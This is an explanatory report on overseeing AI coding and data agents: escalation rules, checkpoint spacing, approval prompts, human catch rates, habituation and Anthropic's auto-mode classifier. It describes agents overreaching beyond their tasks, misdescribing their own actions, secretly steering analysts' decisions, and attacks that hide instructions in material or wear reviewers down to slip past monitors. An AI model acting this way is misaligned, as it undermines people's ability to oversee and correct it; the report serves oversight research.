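The prototype also asks for help when it is stuck, but only after its other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on 162 research questions, with a language model playing the user. It answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The improvement can't be credited to those requests alone, because the simulated user also commented on the plan beforehand and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

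### An escalation rule

A firm can combine these approaches in one rule. The agent must stop and ask a person if any of the following is true:

- its confidence in the action is below a set threshold
- nobody could undo the action
- the action would take the job over its budget.

The word "any" matters because if the firm instead averaged the three into a single score, high confidence could outweigh irreversibility. An agent that was confidently wrong could then delete records without asking.

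For reversible actions, the threshold can come from the rule for clarifying questions. Under that rule, the agent should ask about branches whenever its confidence is below 92.5%.

This works only if the confidence estimates are **calibrated**, meaning that about 95% of the actions to which the agent gives 95% confidence turn out to be right. If only 80% are right, the agent will carry on when the chance of a mistake is 20%, well above the 7.5% at which it should ask. The estimates also have to separate good actions from bad ones. An agent that reports 95% for every merge and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which merges are more likely to be mistakes. Finally, the agent has to estimate the chance that the manager would want the merge, not that the command will run.

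The firm can test calibration on pairs that people have already judged, but it needs a lot of them. If a well-calibrated agent reports 95% confidence on each of 30 pairs, the firm should expect one or two errors. Three wouldn't be surprising, but an agent that is right only 90% of the time would also make about three.

Even a calibrated agent can overlook something it should be unsure about. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report on people who used the Microsoft prototype to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. (The tasks and quotations suggest that these were the same 12 people.) Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. A separate monitor might catch such guesses. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*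 (2026) proposes a benchmark for monitors that look for important choices an agent made without telling the user, along with the evidence the user would need to check those choices.

### Learning the threshold from the user

A system can learn the threshold for asking instead of having it set by hand. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks according to what its user has approved and refused. The researchers first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

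Hedwig applies the user's fixed rules first, such as a ban on changing a certain folder. It then scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier refusals and the model's stated confidence. In the researchers' demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but the software lists it for the user to inspect afterward. The agent has to stop and ask if the score is below 0.20. The middle band is a useful addition to the escalation rule because a slightly doubtful action that is easy to undo doesn't need to interrupt the user.

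Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 changes to a small program, using invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. An AI judge decided that the cautious developer would have wanted to approve four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which was given the cautious developer's wishes as written instructions, asked about two of the four. For the permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none. The researchers ran each condition once and involved no real users, so the test illustrates the design but is very weak evidence that it works better.

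Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible. Because it learns from approvals, a user who approves changes without reading them teaches it to ask less often. The weight given to the model's own confidence increased for every simulated developer, but the researchers did not test whether that confidence was accurate.

### How far apart to place regular checks

A simple model shows what determines how often to schedule regular checks. Suppose the agent makes merges one after another, and at each merge it has a small probability *e* of going off course, for instance by starting to treat a shared telephone number as proof of a match. Someone then has to redo every merge from that point, at *r* minutes each. The accounts colleague checks the work after every *n* merges, and each check takes him *k* minutes.

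Checking costs *k*/*n* minutes per merge. An error is about equally likely anywhere between two checks, so on average it spoils about *n*/2 merges. Errors occur at a rate of *e* per merge, which makes the cost of redoing about *e* × *r* × *n*/2 minutes per merge. The total is

cost per step ≈ *k*/*n* + *e*·*r*·*n*/2.

As checks get further apart, the first term falls and the second rises. The derivative, −*k*/*n*² + *e*·*r*/2, is zero at the cheapest spacing:

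*n* = √(2*k*/(*e*·*r*)).

If a check takes 4 minutes, one merge in 200 goes wrong (*e* = 0.005) and redoing a merge takes 1 minute, the best spacing is √(8/0.005), or 40 merges. A job of 600 merges then needs 15 checks, which take an hour, and the firm should expect to spend about another hour redoing merges. The spacing doesn't need to be exact, since checking every 20 or every 80 merges raises the total time by only a quarter, but checking every merge would take 40 hours.

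So far, the colleague catches every error. Suppose each check catches only half. An error he misses spoils another *n* merges before he gets another chance to find it, and on average he misses it once. It therefore spoils 1.5*n* merges instead of 0.5*n*, and the cost per step becomes *k*/*n* + 1.5·*e*·*r*·*n*. The best spacing is now

*n* = √(*k*/(1.5·*e*·*r*)),

or about 23 merges. Checking and redoing take nearly three and a half hours instead of two.

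This assumes that each check gives him a fresh chance of catching the error, which may be too optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected agents' outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found defects varied a lot. If the colleague never looks at invoice addresses, his tenth check will miss a wrongly merged branch just as his first did.

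The model fails if more frequent checks make him less attentive, as the falling catch rates in long approval sessions suggest they might. Suppose he catches half the errors when he checks every 40 merges, but only a fifth when he checks every 23. With checks every 23 merges, an error survives four checks on average before he finds it, and the total time is almost seven hours, compared with four hours for checks every 40. If the firm had followed the formula and checked more often, the job would have taken longer and errors would have stayed in place longer.

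It also gives no useful answer for irreversible actions, because *r* has no finite value if nobody can redo the work, and a regular check would usually come after the harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if the person arrives after the consequential change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from the outputs alone, so someone has to assess the actions while the system is running.

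An irreversible action therefore needs its own checkpoint immediately before it, even if someone checked the work recently. In the customer-record job, regular checks are enough while the agent works on the copy. The change to the live database needs separate approval, because merges become hard to undo once customers place new orders.

### Testing intermediate checks on people

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a more detailed model of spacing. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel. When a result looked wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

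Their model adds up the expected time for confirming, diagnosing and redoing, then works backward from the last step to find the set of checkpoints that minimizes the total. Unlike the square-root formula, it allows a different reliability for each step, and it places more checks where the agent is likely to fail. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each succeeded 99% of the time. With the same timings, the square-root formula gives a check about every 2 steps at 70% and every 12 at 99%, so it is a reasonable guide despite being simpler.

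In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. The effect depended heavily on when the agent made its mistake:

| Position of the error | Effect of intermediate checks on total time |
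|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Each check also took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the latest steps. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. In simulations, the model did only slightly better than the best schedules that placed checks at random. This suggests that a firm needs roughly the right number of checks, but that their exact positions matter little.

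The experiment is good evidence that early checks save time on short tasks with an unreliable agent, but weaker evidence that they do so on long jobs. The tasks took about four minutes, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. Someone who checks a reliable agent may find nothing for hours. The experiment also measured only time, not the harm done by a wrong flight or a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent seems.

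### What a request for approval must show

A checkpoint helps only if the person can give a sensible answer. "Merge 40 records? Yes/No" gives the accounts colleague nothing to judge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists an independent basis for judgment among the things oversight needs, along with the power to stop the action. A better request might read:

> Do you approve 560 merges in the live customer database? They will mark 560 records as inactive and move 2,310 orders. Twelve other pairs have changed since Monday and are not included. Where telephone numbers differ, I have assumed that the newer one is correct. The original records and invoice addresses are attached for every pair. The administrator can easily reverse a merge until the customer places a new order. You can approve all or some of the merges, change the assumption, or reject the request. If you do not answer by Thursday at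 5 p.m., nothing will change and this request will expire.

Software outside the model should fill in the facts about the action, because an agent's description may not match what it did. Such mismatches were the most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study. In one case, the agent's list of steps gave July 4 as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9.

The request should include the system's assumptions because the person might have chosen differently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Twelve people recognized 65% of wrong answers with the list, 52% with the text and 39% with the flowchart. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the displays,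 so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

The researchers then built the list into a fuller display and compared it with the prototype's usual record of steps in a test with 12 new participants. When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few people, all of these differences are uncertain.

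The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. For the customer records, the request should show a tick beside "no branches merged" only if a program has compared the invoice addresses. Otherwise it should label that statement as the agent's claim.

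People also need to be able to answer with more than yes or no. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to suggest an alternative when the system asked for approval, and two preferred to get several questions at once. Hassan and colleagues propose collecting agents' requests in an inbox and keeping the exchanges permanently. If the accounts colleague explains why two branches are separate, the next reviewer can find his reason.

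### When nobody replies

The colleague will sometimes be ill, in a meeting or slow to reply, so whoever designs the checkpoint has to decide what the agent does when he doesn't answer. If the action is irreversible, the agent should treat his silence as a refusal. If the action is minor and easy to undo, the agent can go ahead and list it for later inspection, as Hedwig does with its middle band.

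An agent waiting for one answer doesn't have to stop the whole job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that software should track which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and carry on with the others. Otherwise, oversight becomes a bottleneck, and organisations have a reason to reduce it. While the agent waits for an answer about branches, it can keep merging records that share a tax number and invoice address, but it can't finish the mailing list, which depends on that answer.

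An unanswered request also needs a reminder, a deputy and an expiry date. Magentic-UI marks a waiting task with a red dot. Most of the people who mentioned the dot found it clear, but two found it confusing. When they returned to a task, some people also had trouble working out what the agent had done, so a reminder should include the full request and a short summary of the work so far. The deputy has to know the subject. The sales manager can answer for the accounts colleague about the mailing, but not about which branches pay separately. Approval should expire too, because a customer may have moved or placed an order since the agent asked.

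None of these studies tested how long a system should wait for an answer. The firm can base the deadline on the job, which has to finish before next month's mailing.

| Checkpoint | Who answers | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reading of the purpose, before it starts | The manager | The agent looks through the records but merges nothing |
| The first 20 merges, then every 40 | The accounts colleague | The agent stops merging but keeps looking for pairs |
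| Possible relatives at one address | The accounts colleague | The agent leaves the records separate and carries on |
| A merge or expense that would exceed the budget | The administrator | The job ends with a list of what remains |
| The final list, before it reaches the live database | The accounts colleague | Nothing changes, and the request expires |

The agent can carry on without an answer about possible relatives. Leaving two records separate does little harm, since if both belong to one person, that person gets two letters.

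## What people catch when they approve actions

The checkpoints for the customer records work only if the accounts colleague reads each request and refuses the bad ones. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programmers, who may answer dozens of an agent's requests in a session.

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared people's approvals with the decisions of the classifier in Claude Code, a second model that judges actions before they run. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether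 the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

Testers refused the command in 143 cases. Their **catch rate**, the share of faulty or dangerous items that a reviewer stops, was 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way.

People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may reflect who the testers were, because those who reach 50 prompts may be people who approve things quickly, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random.

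The testers were not working in their own codebases. Programmers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read a command and know better which folders matter, so they might catch more. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so everyday catch rates could be even lower.

The experiment covered one kind of error, a command that anyone with the right training should recognise as dangerous. It doesn't show how often people catch a mistake that looks reasonable, such as merging the Leeds and York branches. It also leaves out how often testers refused harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

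### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

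This gain is smaller than you would expect from the 13.6% figure. If the testers had been equally likely to refuse a command whether or not the classifier blocked it, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught 6, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. The errors were therefore correlated, meaning that commands that got past the classifier were also more likely to get past a person. Perhaps the danger in those commands was harder to see.

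A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The accounts colleague's knowledge of branches would let him do that, but the testers had no comparable knowledge of the projects in front of them.

### Higher catch rates in other experiments

The closest independent experiments used different designs, and people caught far more in them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe, and many looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had happened earlier. In one example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the report contains data the user didn't agree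 to share.

Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
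| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers still approved 7 of 30 with each of those two displays.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

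The three experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but some differences are likely to matter. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and had only one dangerous command to find. The people in the other two experiments only had to review requests, and saw a bad one every two or three decisions. Hossain and colleagues warn that their even split between safe and unsafe requests is unlike real work, where violations are rare.

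Yan's results also show that people can knowingly approve actions that go beyond the task. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have decided more by whether they would mind the action than by whether the task covered it. Some disagreement about risk is also normal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

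### What approval rates show

Companies can measure how often people approve requests much more easily than how often people catch bad ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The August figure was 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months.

Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have stopped using manual approval. Anthropic argues that a rate as high as 97% suggests many people are approving by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of them all. The low catch rate in the experiment is much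 better evidence of inattention.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. It takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which may well be right. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, and users usually still have the goal in mind when they read them. Plans also describe the agent's proposed steps in ordinary language, whereas a command can be hard even for a programmer to interpret.

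But much of the gap could arise because a plan contains many choices, and a user who dislikes any one of them may send the whole plan back. Suppose a plan contains 16 choices and the user would reject each one 3% of the time, as with single actions. The chance of rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, even if the user pays no more attention to plans than to single actions.

The meaning of a rejection also depends on the options users are given. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval dialogs and finds that some let the user edit an action before approving it, and others let reviewers attach comments to a plan. A user who declines a plan may want only one step changed. The 39% figure therefore includes requests for changes as well as dangers averted, so it is not a catch rate.

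People who push back on a plan can still adopt most of the agent's thinking. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, describes another Anthropic experiment, in which 50 analysts worked with AI agents. Researchers had secretly told the agents to favour one of two reasonable options at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without any influence. Even those who had already stated the opposite preference switched in 60% of cases. Choosing the favoured option wasn't a mistake, since both were defensible, but 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterward thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

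This is a further reason for the accounts colleague to decide how to treat branches before he sees the agent's proposed rule.

### Developers who check the code but not the action

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the low catch rate comes from careless people. It reports a survey that asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

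Developers who closely reviewed their agents' code were hardly more careful than others when approving actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference.

Approving an action is different from reviewing finished code, which the developer sees as a list of changes and can return to later. An approval prompt interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict what a command will do. The command's effects may never appear in the code, for instance if it sends a password to another computer. Still, developers who inspected lists of changes reported approving four sensitive types of action without close review less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a list gives people something concrete to check.

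Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. After the adjustment, the odds of often approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

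The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether learning about incidents makes people careless. The effect could run the other way, since a developer who lets an agent do more may see more go wrong. Factors the survey didn't measure, such as deadlines, could also affect both answers. Some people also tend to tick more boxes or choose higher ratings throughout a questionnaire, which makes unrelated answers look connected.

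The answers are also self-reported, and each developer had to decide what "close review" meant. Skipping close review can be sensible for a familiar command, so the 61% figure measures a habit, not a failure rate. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions to remove duplicates, careless answers and bots, and some of the remaining answers could still be false. The survey shows that a firm can't assume developers who review code carefully also approve actions carefully, but it is much weaker evidence about what would improve approvals.

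### Habituation

Research on security warnings suggests that even careful people may approve dangerous actions because of **habituation**, the weakening of a person's response to something that recurs without consequence. A programmer reads the first permission prompt, sees that the command is harmless, and approves it because refusing would delay the work. After dozens of similar prompts, the familiar look of the box is enough to trigger the click, so the programmer may approve a dangerous command without reading it.

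Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in which people tended to accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Wu and colleagues cite brain-imaging research by Anderson and colleagues (2015), who found that people habituate less to warnings whose appearance changes. This suggests that a firm could recover some attention by making the request to change the live database look quite unlike the routine questions about pairs of records. If it used the new design for everything, people would presumably get used to that too.

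What is usually called "approval fatigue" includes habituation, tiredness and some people's reasonable judgement that reading isn't worth the time. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a command properly and one command in a thousand is dangerous. A programmer who reads them all spends about five and a half hours for each dangerous command. That is worthwhile if the command could destroy a live database, but not if someone could undo the damage in ten minutes.

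Each explanation has a different remedy. Rest helps a tired reviewer, changing how requests look may help a habituated one, and a reviewer who has decided that reading requests isn't worthwhile needs fewer, more important ones. Anthropic's figures for early and late prompts can't distinguish among the three explanations. Wu and colleagues still list falling attention over a session as a hypothesis for future research.

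*Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system's routine requests use up attention that the dangerous one needs, though most people would think that system safer. But sending fewer prompts may not help much. In Yan's experiment, one group answered only the ten requests that a model had escalated, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the group that answered all 18. The sessions may have been too short for either group to become habituated.

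Uninformative prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

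Attackers could also exploit habituation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how susceptible 303 people were to deception through an agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy.

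### Replacing approvals with automated checks

If people mostly approve actions by habit, a firm can let software make the routine decisions. For example, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

The classifier can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In March, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A quick first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

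Even if the classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks may be mistaken. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken. A mistaken block does little harm if the agent can find another way to do the task, as it usually does in Claude Code. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

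The dangerous actions that get through are harder to deal with. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and a manager who asks for a tidier customer list hasn't agreed to deletions. An attentive user has an advantage that the classifier can't easily match, because she knows what she meant.

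The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. This makes the check more independent of the agent, though both are Claude models and could still miss the same problems.

Outside evidence is mixed and limited. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a deliberately difficult test of 128 requests that left the target or the level of risk unclear. Yan notes that automated checks missed some of the overreaching actions in that test. Hossain and colleagues built a different monitor, which tracks where the data in each file came from. When it could block actions, harmful ones fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor had incomplete records and blocked whatever it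 couldn't judge, only 76.7% of harmless tasks finished.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Another model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data.

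The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of running a project's tests, and doubts that any version of the classifier could stop it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

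Developers can at least improve a classifier after it fails. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Developers therefore have to retest the classifier after each update.

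Sending every blocked action to a person can undo much of the benefit. In Yan's experiment, the model escalated all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46% of them. A third group, who had written their own rules in advance, mostly chose "ask me" and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions sent to them under those rules. They still felt about as much in control as everyone else. Refusing an action the firm never wants is safer than asking a person to approve it.

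Anthropic doesn't recommend automated approval for everything. Its March launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advises running auto mode in isolated environments. In August, the company still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

This advice seems to conflict with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if the review is different from clicking through prompts during other work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes the same distinction, calling the classifier arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully. Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for careful review of production changes, so the advice is based on judgement rather than a measured advantage.

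The accounts colleague should therefore approve the final list of merges as a separate task, with the original records in front of him and enough time to reject some of the merges.

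## Giving feedback while the work is under way

The accounts colleague reviews the first 20 merges and then every 40, so he can correct the agent long before it presents a final list. How much this helps depends on what he tells the agent, how well the agent uses it, and whether the work so far is worth repairing.

### What each kind of feedback lets the agent infer

Suppose the colleague finds that the agent has merged Pennine Travel with Moss Design. The two companies rent rooms in the same serviced office, so they share a telephone number and an invoice address. The manager's request mentioned that companies sometimes change their names, and the agent has adopted the rule that customers with the same telephone number are the same customer. The colleague could respond in several ways.

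| Kind of feedback | What he might write | What the agent can infer | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "This merge is wrong." | These two records should stay apart | Which part of its reasoning failed |
| Located error | "A shared telephone number doesn't prove they are one customer." | Its rule is unsafe | What to rely on instead |
| Correction | "Separate them, and merge only if the tax numbers match." | What to do with this pair and later ones | What to do when a tax number is missing |
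| Missing fact | "That number is the switchboard of a serviced office." | Why the rule failed here, and which other records to check | Whether the rule is safe elsewhere |
| Example | "Pennine Travel and Pennine Tours are one customer. Moss Design is another." | How to treat these three records | Which of several possible rules the example illustrates |
| Changed requirement | "The manager now wants a separate record for each person we deal with." | The goal has changed | Whether to redo merges that were right under the old goal |

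Telling an agent only that a result is wrong can make things worse if the agent draws the wrong lesson. An agent merging customer records, for example, might decide that companies with different names are never the same customer, and stop merging records for companies that have changed their names. Reviewers should also say when a requirement has changed, because an agent that mistakes the change for a correction may throw out a matching rule that was working.

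Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared verdicts, located errors and full corrections as feedback. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, on subjects such as programming and mathematics, and had another model plant errors in them. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users. A model then tried to improve the flawed answer, and the table shows how often it removed the planted error.

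| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B, a small model |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Located error | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Full correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors without any feedback. Of the errors it would otherwise have left, a verdict removed about a quarter, feedback locating the error removed about half, and a full correction removed about two thirds. These fractions are rough because the researchers tested the two weaker kinds of feedback on fewer answers.

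The planted errors mostly conflicted with general knowledge or with the rest of the answer, which is why the model could find so many alone. An agent can't work out from general knowledge that a particular telephone number belongs to a switchboard, so the colleague's feedback should matter more than these figures suggest. It is also worth his writing a sentence about the rule, because that affects every later merge, whereas a verdict fixes only one.

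### How often people interrupt an agent

The colleague has scheduled his checks, but people can also interrupt an agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published study of when they do so. It used records of whole Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the records, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read them to check its work.

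A turn in this study runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. People who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also approved fewer actions by hand. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was over 40%.

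Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their cause. These were the most common reasons.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
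| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

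### Whether experienced users watch more closely

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who has turned approvals off can stop an action only by stepping in. But the same figures could arise without anyone watching more closely.

Turns may get longer as users gain experience. An agent that runs longer gives its user more opportunities to interrupt, so the rate of interruptions per turn can rise while the rate per action falls. Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if turns grew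 by the same proportion with experience, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 130.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a footnote, along with the effect of Claude Code's default settings. New users had to approve actions by default at the time, whether or not they preferred to supervise that way. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start than those who gave up after 20.

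The reasons people abandoned turns show that many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. If the overall mix of reasons also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less enthusiastic reading of the study, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

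The study shows that many experienced users still supervise the agent, since they have to be watching to interrupt it. It can't show whether they interrupt when they should, because nobody counted the turns in which the agent went wrong and the user let it continue. The approval figures also predate Anthropic's decision to make automatic review the default on most plans, so letting actions run is now weak evidence of a user's experience or trust.

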